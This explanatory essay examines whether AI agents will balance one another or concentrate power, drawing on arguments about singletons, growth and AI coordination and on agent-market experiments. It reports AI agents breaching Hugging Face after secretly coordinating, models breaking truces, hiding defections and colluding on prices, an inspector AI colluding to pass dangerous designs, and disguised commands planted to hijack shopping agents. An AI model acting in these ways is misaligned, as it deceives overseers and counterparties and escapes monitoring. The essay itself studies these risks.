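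A coalition that succeeds may still leave few independent actors. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is 0.16 at the start of the example, equivalent to about six equal holders. If the eight AIs formed two equal blocs, each under one command, the index would rise to 0.5. Power would be balanced between the blocs, but the AIs inside them would have little independence.

### Growing without a fight

Conquest gives weaker actors a reason to unite, but peaceful growth might not alarm them until it is too late. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate by producing more than everyone else combined, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

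As with AI research, steady exponential growth would leave the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's unchanged. But growth might speed up for a while after AGI, because machines could build and improve other machines. The leader would enter this period first and pull further ahead the longer growth kept accelerating. According to Forethought's summary of the argument, the leader could end up with more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard to do so.

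In a hypothetical example, two economies start at the same size and grow in the same way, but one starts a year later. The first doubling takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the leader has completed four doublings, it is 16 times its original size, while the follower hasn't completed its first. The leader then has about 90 per cent of their combined output, though its methods are no better.

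Doubling times can't keep getting shorter forever, because factories take time to build. Once both economies reach the shortest possible doubling time, their shares stop changing, and the final ratio depends on how many doublings fit into the lag. With a one-year lag, the leader ends up four times as large as the follower if the minimum doubling time is six months, and about 4,000 times as large if it is one month.

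By the same calculation, the leader would outweigh a coalition of seven followers, all a year behind, only if the minimum doubling time was below about 4.3 months. For comparison, the world economy has recently taken a few decades to double. If AI could run factories that copy themselves within weeks, we should expect the leader to outgrow any coalition, but the seven followers have a chance if construction, mining and power supplies keep the doubling time above half a year.

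Davidson sets aside the possibility of other countries intervening by force, which is what a balancing coalition would threaten. Trade and the spread of technology could also help followers. For instance, a leader that sold its best machines abroad would grow richer but also help its customers catch up. One reader of the essay argued that even a small country could outgrow the world with a large enough head start, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Like Kokotajlo's argument about leads, this argument assumes that AI wouldn't also speed up copying.

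Human organisations eventually grow too large to manage, which has helped keep any one of them from taking over. Officials pursue their own interests, and orders get distorted as they are passed down. Millidge thinks AIs might largely escape this problem, since copies with the same goals can cooperate more easily. If so, a large AI could keep gaining from growth after an empire or a company would have stopped, which would favour whichever AI was ahead.

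### Selection for AIs that expand

Even if no single AI outgrows the others, competition may change which kinds of AI exist. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that do well. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs that replace people, deceive others and gain power.

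A small difference in growth rates is enough to upset a balance of power if it lasts. Suppose 99 per cent of resources belong to AIs that spend a tenth of their income on helping people, and 1 per cent to AIs that reinvest everything. If the reinvesting AIs double their resources each year and the generous ones grow theirs by 90 per cent, the reinvesting AIs will hold half of all resources after about 90 years. This can happen without any AI attacking another. The generous AIs keep getting richer, but their share of the total falls.

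The usual reply is that an AI can postpone its generosity. It could expand as fast as any competitor until the competition ends and help people afterwards, so caring about people wouldn't slow it down. This requires the AI to pass its values on accurately to every copy and successor. If doing so is difficult or takes a lot of resources, lineages that don't do it will spread faster. Postponement would also do little for people who needed help during the competition.

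Hendrycks's argument about selection would still be correct if hundreds of equally fast-growing AIs filled the world and kept each other in check, because selection favours a type of AI rather than a single AI. The argument therefore counts mainly against the hope that a balance among AIs would protect human interests. But selection could also concentrate power if the trait that spreads best is the ability to cooperate closely. A large group of copies with identical goals might then outcompete a looser alliance, and the result would be very like a single winner.

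### The singleton hypothesis and a failed forecast

Bostrom expects an eventual singleton partly because people have organised themselves into larger and larger units over time, from small bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently international organisations. Better surveillance and communication make larger units easier to govern. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 largely self-governing territories in 1648, and a handful of states now cover the same land. But empires have also broken up, which is largely why the United Nations has grown from 51 members at its founding to 193 today.

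A balance of power has to survive every shock, because a singleton may need to form only once to end it for good. If a singleton had a 1 per cent chance of forming each year and then lasted for ever, the chance of having one would be 63 per cent after a century and 95 per cent after three. These figures depend heavily on the singleton being permanent. If every singleton instead had a 2 per cent chance of breaking up each year, the world would have one only a third of the time in the long run. Past empires all broke up, but an AI singleton might last longer because an AI doesn't die of old age and might be able to pass on its goals unchanged and spot any rival early.

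A balance could also become permanent. Millidge thinks defenders would have the advantage in wars between distant stars, so AIs that had settled different regions of space might hold them indefinitely. This would make the period before settlement critical, because an AI that stopped its rivals from launching spacecraft could take nearly everything outside the solar system without defeating them on Earth.

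Richard Ngo, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, suspects that a unipolar future seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. One sentence can describe a world government, but a stable world with many powers depends on thousands of treaties, habits and deterrents that nobody could list in advance. Ngo also objects to theories in which a single agent gains more and more computing power, because many agents might gain it together, which could leave the dynamics between them much as they were. This is the equal-growth case of the worked example. Someone who expects growth to accelerate, and the leader to enter the fast period first, will not accept it as the default.

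The philosopher Bertrand Russell's writing on nuclear weapons is a test case for Ngo's suspicion. In 1950 he predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government with a monopoly on the major weapons would rule the world. None of them happened, and hostile powers with enough bombs to destroy each other lasted out the century, although Russell could see no way for them to do so.

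Defenders of the prediction say Russell expected weapons to keep improving quickly. But hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and no country could reliably shoot down a large missile attack. If AI restarted rapid military progress, his reasoning might apply again. However, Russell also thought war would come simply because the Soviet Union would acquire a considerable stock of bombs, and it acquired one without war following. He seems to have underrated how far fear of retaliation would restrain both sides. They even agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, so that neither could hope to escape retaliation.

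Russell's failed prediction is stronger evidence that he was overconfident than that the outcome he feared could not happen. If his wording meant a 90 per cent chance within fifty years, it implied a risk of about 4.5 per cent a year. A risk of 1 per cent a year would leave a 60 per cent chance of getting through fifty years, so the peaceful outcome is compatible with a risk of that size. But over three centuries, even that smaller risk would almost certainly end the balance. Russell's mistake therefore shows that a balance can last much longer than clever people expect, perhaps long enough to matter a great deal, but not that it can last indefinitely.

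### Would AIs make binding bargains?

A balance could also end by agreement. Fearon's point that both sides can gain by settling applies to the worked example. Suppose a war between the leader and the seven rivals would destroy 20 of the 100 units, and the leader would have a 30 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80. The leader can then expect 24 units from fighting, and its rivals 56. Any settlement that leaves the leader with between 24 and 44 units is better for both sides than war. Trust is again the obstacle, because a leader that keeps growing can break the settlement next year and demand more.

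Yudkowsky thinks advanced AIs could solve this problem. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that AIs able to reason about each other's code could coordinate so well that a group of them would probably behave as a single agent. This would defeat plans to keep AIs safe by making them check each other. In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and another inspects the designs, and the two secretly want different things. The designer could commit to sharing the universe equally with any inspector that lets a dangerous design through. An inspector able to verify the commitment would have a reason to approve the design.

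Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues proved in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that programs can reach a simple agreement of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The paper describes a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise betrays. When two such programs play each other, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. They betray a program that always betrays, so it gains nothing from them.

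The proof applies to short programs that both players can read. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove much about what it will do. An AI would also have to know that its rival was running the code it displayed and would keep running it. Yudkowsky's claim concerns much more capable systems, which might design successors simple enough to verify or build a jointly controlled machine to enforce the deal. If they succeeded, the result would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though no AI had outgrown the rest.

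Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI progress, thinks that the ability to coordinate doesn't follow automatically from intelligence and will increase gradually, at different rates in different AIs. He expects that people will probably hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans do, so people would no longer be in charge by the time AIs could coordinate flawlessly. Because power would concentrate slowly, people could notice it and pull back if the drawbacks became too great.

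Barnett also argues that law, compromise and trade emerge fairly reliably among agents with different goals and unequal power. Working within a legal system usually leaves even the strong better off than war would. The system can survive even when one group's members coordinate especially well. Large companies, for example, are far better organised than their customers, but they mostly sue and lobby instead of seizing property.

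The comparison with companies leaves out the state, which can overrule any company. No such authority exists above states, and strong states have often traded with weak ones but have also conquered them. A strong party keeps to the rules when it needs the others' cooperation or fears what they could do together. Barnett's legal order may therefore depend on the balance of power among AIs. If so, it can't be relied on to preserve that balance once one AI outweighs the rest.

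Yudkowsky and Barnett disagree most about timing. If AIs gain the ability to make unbreakable bargains suddenly, or while people still depend on them to watch each other, the checks fail without warning. A slower change gives laws time to adapt, though it can still end in a single bloc. Ngo adds that even agents with the same goals may not trust each other, since each can be unsure what the other wants and may prefer to hold the resources itself. He thinks shared habits such as honesty can matter more than shared aims. For example, sellers in some small towns leave goods beside an unattended money box, and customers pay even though their aims in life differ widely.

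### What AI agents have done so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's August 2026 report, about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

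This is strong evidence that separate agents don't always stay separate. Any plan to have AI agents guard against each other has to allow for the possibility that they will find a way to talk and then cooperate, at a scale no human supervisor could follow message by message. It is much weaker evidence about bids for power. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. They were also not serious rivals, because they came from one developer and one agent could succeed without another losing. The number of participants alone doesn't show whether the other 500 objected, failed or never got involved.

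In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds in a simulated market. The agents couldn't send messages and saw only past prices and results. Each was supposed to maximise its own long-run profit, and nobody suggested that they collude. Prices still settled above the competitive level, and the agents' notes to themselves expressed concern about starting a price war. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level.

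Each agent was looking after only its own profits, so they hadn't formed an alliance. But two sellers that both avoid a price war can harm customers as much as a cartel would. More powerful AIs might similarly settle into a stable division of markets or territory without any agreement for a regulator to find. A few large AIs could then remain independent of one another while leaving everyone else worse off.

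Agents that can talk have also colluded openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, described one case in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Several agents ran competing vending machines with instructions to make as much money as they could. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to charge the same prices, but it also steered one of them towards expensive suppliers and kept the good ones to itself. Rivals can thus combine against a third party while still working against each other. This is closer to the shifting alliances in Millidge's games than to Yudkowsky's single agent.

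Much of the other evidence comes from copies of one model, which may cooperate for reasons that don't apply to rivals. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If an agent believes the other player will make the same choice as itself with probability q, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from betraying, so cooperation looks better if q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. For an identical copy facing the same situation, q may be close to 1, but for an unrelated AI it could be nearer one half, which makes betrayal look better. Philosophers dispute whether an agent should reason like this, because its choice doesn't cause the other's. But models trained on human writing may do it anyway, or may cooperate just because their training gave them the same cooperative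 habits.

Those habits vary between models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) set up small societies, each made up of copies of one model. Agents could give up some of their resources so that another agent received twice as much. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and newcomers could learn from their strategies. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much richer than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn did better than those of GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude societies did even better. The models are now old, but the experiment shows that it is unsafe to generalise from copies of one model to AI agents as a whole.

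Tests on copies of one model can show whether agents can find each other, divide up work and hide their activity. To learn whether rivals would combine, researchers need models from different developers, with goals that really conflict and something to gain by breaking a promise. Whether rivals would combine also matters for plans in which one AI checks another's work. If two rival AIs were nearly equal in strength and remained opposed, people with few resources could still tip the balance by choosing a side.

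## Do stronger AI agents already get more than weaker ones?

People have begun to let AI agents buy, sell and run small businesses for them. Researchers can therefore test Sutton's fourth step on a small scale by putting agents built on different models into the same market and seeing which end up with more. Stronger agents usually end up with more, though their advantage varies a lot with the task and the rules.

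### Bargaining for colleagues

Anthropic ran the most realistic of these tests on its own staff in December 2025 (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents haggled with each other on Slack without consulting the employees. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

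The company ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Because assignment was random, differences between the employees or their belongings are unlikely to explain the results.

People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Comparing prices for the same item across all four runs, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is about a fifth of the $12 median price. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. However, the deals that took place were not a random selection, so these figures overstate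 Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at spotting good opportunities.

The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no detectable difference to prices once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices.

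### Wider gaps between models

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models that differed more in ability. The agents negotiated over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different budgets for the buyer, for a total of roughly 20,000 negotiations. Only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost.

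To measure how much a party loses by having a weaker agent, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself as the baseline, then replaced one side with another model. They used 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal.

| Weaker agent | Extra paid as buyer | Drop in price as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

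Zhu and colleagues describe the last column as the drop in the seller's earnings, but profit falls by a larger percentage because the seller still has to pay for the goods. If the goods cost 80 per cent of the usual price, a 14 per cent price cut reduces profit from 20 to 6 per cent of that price, a loss of 70 per cent.

OpenAI's o3 was best at holding prices up as a seller, but it closed fewer deals than average and did not make the most money. GPT-4.1 combined good prices with more sales, and its total profit was 13.3 times GPT-3.5's. In a separate test of six sizes of Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger models bargained better as both buyers and sellers. This is clearer evidence that capability matters, because the six models had the same developer and similar training.

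Weak models also made mistakes that had little to do with bargaining. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price.

One result favours people with less money. Buying agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller than that of agents with small budgets. An agent that knows its owner is rich may not try very hard. No people took part in these negotiations, so we can't tell whether a user would have noticed the losses.

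### How small advantages add up

Anthropic's figures show what a few dollars per deal could amount to. Each of the 186 deals had two parties, so the average employee took part in about 5.4 deals. If half were sales and half were purchases, someone with Haiku instead of Opus would have lost

2.7 × $2.68 + 2.7 × $2.45 ≈ $14

during the experiment, which lasted a week. A year of such weeks would cost about $720. That is a noticeable amount of money, but it grows in a straight line, and nobody loses control of their life over it.

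The gap would grow much faster for a trader who put all the proceeds back into new stock. Relative to the average price of $20.05, Opus's advantage was about 13.4 per cent when selling and 12.2 per cent when buying. Suppose a trader using Haiku buys goods, resells them and just breaks even. A trader using Opus would multiply its money in each round by

1.134 / 0.878 ≈ 1.29

and after ten rounds it would have about 13 times as much as the trader using Haiku. No real market would allow this for long, because the trader would run out of bargains and of people with worse agents. But the difference between $14 a week and a thirteenfold gap comes entirely from reinvestment, as the advantage per deal is the same in both cases.

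The losing side could remove the advantage by upgrading. In the first example, Opus would be worth buying if the upgrade from Haiku cost less than $14 a week. If everyone upgraded, the seller's extra $2.68 and the buyer's $2.45 saving would nearly cancel out, and the average price would rise by only 23 cents. So most of the bargaining advantage is money moving from one party to the other, though the extra deals Opus completed may have left both better off. People would also have to upgrade again whenever a better model appeared, and those who think their deals are fair have little reason to.

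### When speed beats quality

In larger markets, an agent has to find a trading partner before it can bargain. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents, and ran each experiment five times. The customers wanted particular dishes from a restaurant or particular jobs from a contractor, along with features such as parking. The researchers scored each purchase as

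U = V × F − P

where U is the benefit to the customer, V is the value of getting everything the customer needs, and P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every need and 0 otherwise, so buying the wrong meal loses the whole price.

When the market gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Qwen3-14b did badly, sometimes stopping before it had paid and sometimes buying far too much. But the ranking changed when agents had to search for themselves and choose from a long list. With a hundred search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and by only 4 per cent with the older GPT-4o.

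Manipulating a weak agent could bring in much more than haggling well with it. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put invented awards, scare stories about competitors or disguised commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all three. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent every payment to the business that had hidden a command.

For the businesses, replying quickly mattered more than anything else the researchers measured. Customers' agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and most almost never chose the third. The researchers estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business with a small, fast model could therefore take customers from one with a more capable but slower model. In the persuasion experiments, too, much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. In a marketplace,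 though, the advantage of speed depends on a flaw in the customers' agents, which developers might fix by making the agents wait for several offers.

### Agents in direct competition

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by Andon Labs in which each agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In a round that Futurism reported in February 2026, each agent started with $500. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs, and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500.

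Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the only open-weight model of the three, competed in the July 2026 round of the Arena version, where Opus 4.6 had earlier talked its competitors into fixing prices. The Japanese site TechFeed gives balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 had 18 per cent of the money, compared with a third under an equal split. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, is 0.37 for the three balances, only slightly above the 0.33 for equal balances. The weakest agent did much worse than the others, but no agent came close to taking over the market.

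Opus 5 was the least scrupulous competitor. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. It also paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across all six runs. After abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 didn't disclose this for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut its prices. Kimi K3, the losing agent, didn't know what was happening either. Opus 5 still finished slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

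Some agents also tried to control their competitors. Opus 5 offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, though nobody had told it to become a wholesaler. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes another Claude model's similar plan to lock a competitor into a relationship "where I control the supply chain". Such deals are closer to power over others than a high bank balance is, because a rival that accepted Opus 5's offer would no longer set its own prices.

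Not every Claude model behaves this way. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released before Fable 5 and Opus 5, formed fewer price cartels than its predecessors and used none of their deceptive or power-seeking tactics, but also performed worse. How much an agent earns therefore depends on both its ability and what its training has made it willing to do.

The largest advantage appeared in a contest designed to have one winner. In *Agent Island*, language models cooperate, fight and persuade one another until a single player wins. Over 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 had an estimated skill of 5.64, and GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10. If these scores are on the logarithmic scale usual for this kind of ranking, the chance that GPT-5.5 finishes ahead of GPT-5.2 is

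1 / (1 + e^−(5.64 − 3.10)) ≈ 0.93

This is good evidence that one model can be reliably better at a game of alliances and persuasion. We can infer little from it about whether winners take everything in other settings, because this game's rules required that outcome.

### Do users move to the best model?

Weaker models still get substantial use, at least on OpenRouter, which sells programmers access to many developers' models through a single service. According to the company's published analysis of its traffic, open-weight models handled about a third of the text by late 2025, even though the best closed models were more capable. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, because they can switch models unusually easily. Cheap models would also have a smaller share of spending than of text.

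Weaker models can survive by being cheaper. In Google's *Android Bench 2.0*, a set of 30 programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 32.7, and a full run cost about $215. GPT 6 Luna scored 10.7 for about $5. Each point cost $6.59 with Opus 5.5 and 50 cents with Luna. Paying 40 times as much for Opus 5.5 makes sense only if Luna can't do the task. But weaker models aren't always cheaper. Kimi K3 scored 12.0 and cost $418 per run.

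A better agent is also worth more in a bigger deal. A buyer who would otherwise overpay by 2 per cent saves $8,000 on a $400,000 house but 24 cents on a $12 lamp, so we should expect the strongest agents to spread first in property, finance and large-scale purchasing, with cheaper ones handling everyday shopping. Zhu and colleagues worry about a consumer's small model, running on a phone, dealing with a big merchant's much stronger one in a data centre. The merchant can spread the cost of its agent over thousands of customers, while each customer loses too little to make paying for a better agent worthwhile.

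### What a better experiment would change

In all these experiments, people gave the agents their goals, so the results show what stronger agents can get when told to compete, not what they would seek for themselves. The stakes were also small. The organisers controlled which actions were possible, and no agent could seize a competitor's money by force, which protected weak agents in a way that a lawless world would not. But the weak agents usually couldn't switch to a better model or learn from one round to the next, which may have made their disadvantage look more permanent than it would be in practice.

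The most important restriction to remove is the one on reinvestment. The agents couldn't spend their winnings on more computing power, so the experiments couldn't test whether an early advantage leads to a larger one. Researchers could let every agent in a simulated market buy longer thinking time, additional copies or a stronger model, and compare the results with an otherwise identical market where none of them can. If the leader's share kept growing only in the market with reinvestment, that would be direct evidence for the single-leader reading of Sutton's fourth step, whereas it would be evidence against that reading if the weaker agents used their first profits to upgrade and caught up.

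This experiment could keep the assigned goals and the enforced rules. Removing the rules as well would show whether agents turn to theft or sabotage when trade no longer benefits them, but it would be much riskier. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

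## Does the power belong to AI agents or to the people who control them?

In Anthropic's market experiment, AI agents negotiated for employees, who kept the goods, including a snowboard and ping-pong balls. The agents owned nothing afterwards, however well they had negotiated. If AI agents continue to work this way, power would belong to the people they work for, even if the strongest agents won every negotiation.

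Some researchers expect power to stay with the people who control AI agents, and they fear the result because owners and rulers with obedient AI might no longer need anybody else. Narayanan and Kapoor expect laws and institutions to keep control of the technology. Others think people will hand over one decision after another to AI until owning the machines gives little power, even if no AI tries to take over.

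### Ruling without other people's help

Even a brutal ruler needs soldiers who obey, officials who do the paperwork and workers who pay taxes. Dean Ball (2026), who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, starts from this dependence in his launch post for the company's *AI Futures* blog, where he writes in a personal capacity. All political power so far, he argues, has needed the cooperation of a great many people, and AI could end that. The mechanism has four steps:

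1. Autonomous weapons and surveillance systems take over the work of soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order.
2. AI systems take over the work of officials, who can delay an order or leak it.
3. Data centres earn much of the country's income, so the government can live on taxing them instead of wages.
4. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies then cost the ruler little, so the ruler has less reason to make concessions to avoid them.

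The AI doesn't have to want anything, and voting can continue throughout. Ball uses James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist only on paper.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described the same change as a loss of bargaining power in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025. Nearly everyone now has labour to sell, and although a government can lock people up, it can't simply take their skills. If AI could do everything of economic value, most people would have nothing to withhold. A billionaire today has to find people with the right skills and persuade them to help, but with AI, the billionaire could just pay for more copies. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives two examples of how many people large projects have needed. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and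 Amazon needs 1.5 million.

*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that a small group could seize a country. One protection against coups is that many people usually have to go along with them. Suppose each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or warning the authorities, and a single refusal or warning is enough to stop the plot. A coup that needs 500 people then gets through 0.7 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰), but one that needs 20 gets through 82 per cent of the time. Real coups can survive some refusals. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough because they persuaded other forces to stay out.

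If copies of one AI model replaced the other 480 people, the copies would probably all decide the same way. Every copy would refuse and the coup would fail if the developer had successfully trained the model to obey the law, but none would refuse if the developer had trained it to obey the president. The check on a coup would then depend on whoever trained the model instead of on hundreds of people deciding for themselves.

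80,000 Hours describes several ways control over AI could go wrong. A government might openly train military AI to obey one official instead of the law. A developer might give its models a secret loyalty to a few people, and those models could pass it on to later models they helped build. Auditors with weaker AI might not detect this loyalty. An outside attacker with far better hacking abilities could take over or disable an army's systems.

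Hadshar mostly expects softer methods. In the future she imagines for the United States, elections continue, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over who will hand out the most. Voters, who are getting richer, go along with it, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and what the country invests in. This is the power over the agenda that Dahl's critics had in mind.

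The oligarchs or plotters might not stay in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who replace their human helpers with AI have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and no longer have enough people to restrain it. An attempted human takeover could therefore make an AI takeover much easier. Would-be rulers might see this and hold back, which 80,000 Hours lists as one reason power might stay distributed. But this fear wouldn't deter someone who wrongly trusted their AI to be loyal.

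80,000 Hours' discussion of this objection also includes more general reasons. AI may not become very good at persuasion or AI research, or the feedback from AI to faster AI research may be weak, in which case no developer could keep a large lead. Ordinary regulation might spread the gains and prevent misuse. Voters, journalists and most people who are powerful today would lose from extreme concentration, so they would fight it if they could see it coming. Power is also fairly dispersed at the start, with no country accounting for more than a quarter of world output and no company for as much as 1 per cent.

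The argument about leads counters the fear that one company will dominate, but competition between companies wouldn't help workers much. If ten companies with equally good AI automated every job, workers would have no more labour to withhold than if one company had done it. They could still gain something if the companies competed for customers or political allies, but this would give them less leverage than being able to stop production by refusing to work.

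### What people allow AI to do

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence, and they regard AI as another tool. They therefore think that comparing human and machine intelligence is the wrong focus. They accept that AI will become more capable, but think its power will depend on the access people give it, which can be less than it is able to use.

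Engineers already have many ways to limit a system they don't fully trust, and these don't require the AI to have good values. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its job requires, so a customer-service agent might be able to issue refunds of up to $50 but not open the payroll. Circuit breakers halt a system when something abnormal happens, much as stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor also list monitoring, audits, fail-safes and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program can't do certain things.

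The slow adoption they predict would also give institutions time to adjust. Narayanan notes in slides for a World Bank conference that a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so users, companies and lawmakers get several chances to intervene. In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not. If they are right and other jobs are similar, workers will keep much of the leverage that Hadshar expects them to lose.

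A company that restricts its AI may lose business to one that doesn't. Liability can correct this. Suppose human checks cost a company $1 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $50 million accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If the company has to pay for all the damage it causes, the checks save it an average of $2 million a year, so it keeps them. If victims can recover only a quarter of their losses, the checks save it an average of $500,000 a year, less than they cost, so it has a financial reason to drop them.

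Control through law therefore works best for harms with identifiable victims and a company rich enough to compensate them. It works less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company, or for a slow loss of influence that no individual could take to court. Courts also can't make rival armies keep tight control of their AI. More broadly, Hadshar suggests that existing checks and balances, which developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed, may not restrain a small group whose AI workforce can finish a project before a committee can meet to review it.

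### Handing over control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI schemes against them and each one does what its user asks. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and perhaps even more because these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, and other companies make what those workers want to buy with their wages. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

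Competition gives everyone a reason to weaken human control over AI agents. A company whose managers review every decision is slower than a rival that lets its AI decide, so the rival attracts the customers and investors. AI workers are also cheaper to copy than people are to train, and employers pay no payroll taxes or minimum wage for them. When students expect machines to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which makes employers depend on the machines even more. Governments face similar pressure from military rivals. Each choice can be sensible for the person who makes it, because holding out means losing ground to competitors.

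People could become richer while this happened. In this invented example, the economy triples in size, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 30 per cent, and the government taxes all income at 30 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 90 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 27 |
| Tax from all other income | 12 | 63 |
| Wages' share of tax revenue | 60% | 30% |

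Workers who earn 50% more than before and pay more tax than ever may see little to protest about, even if the government gets most of its money from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or a similar source and so has less need to listen to its citizens. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

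Kulveit and colleagues think the usual remedy, taxing AI to pay everyone an income, would only move the problem, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. They expect culture to change in a similar way. Very destructive ideologies have tended to die out because they needed living followers, but AI systems could keep one going without human followers. Human culture might also flourish while losing its influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America, for example, now have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their communities have little say in how the surrounding states develop.

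Norway weakens the comparison with oil states, because it was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and still is one. Pensioners weaken it too, since most no longer work but politicians still court their votes. People can evidently keep political power after they stop being economically necessary, at least where strong institutions already exist. However, human officials count those votes and human police enforce the result, and in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario AI takes over much of that work as well.

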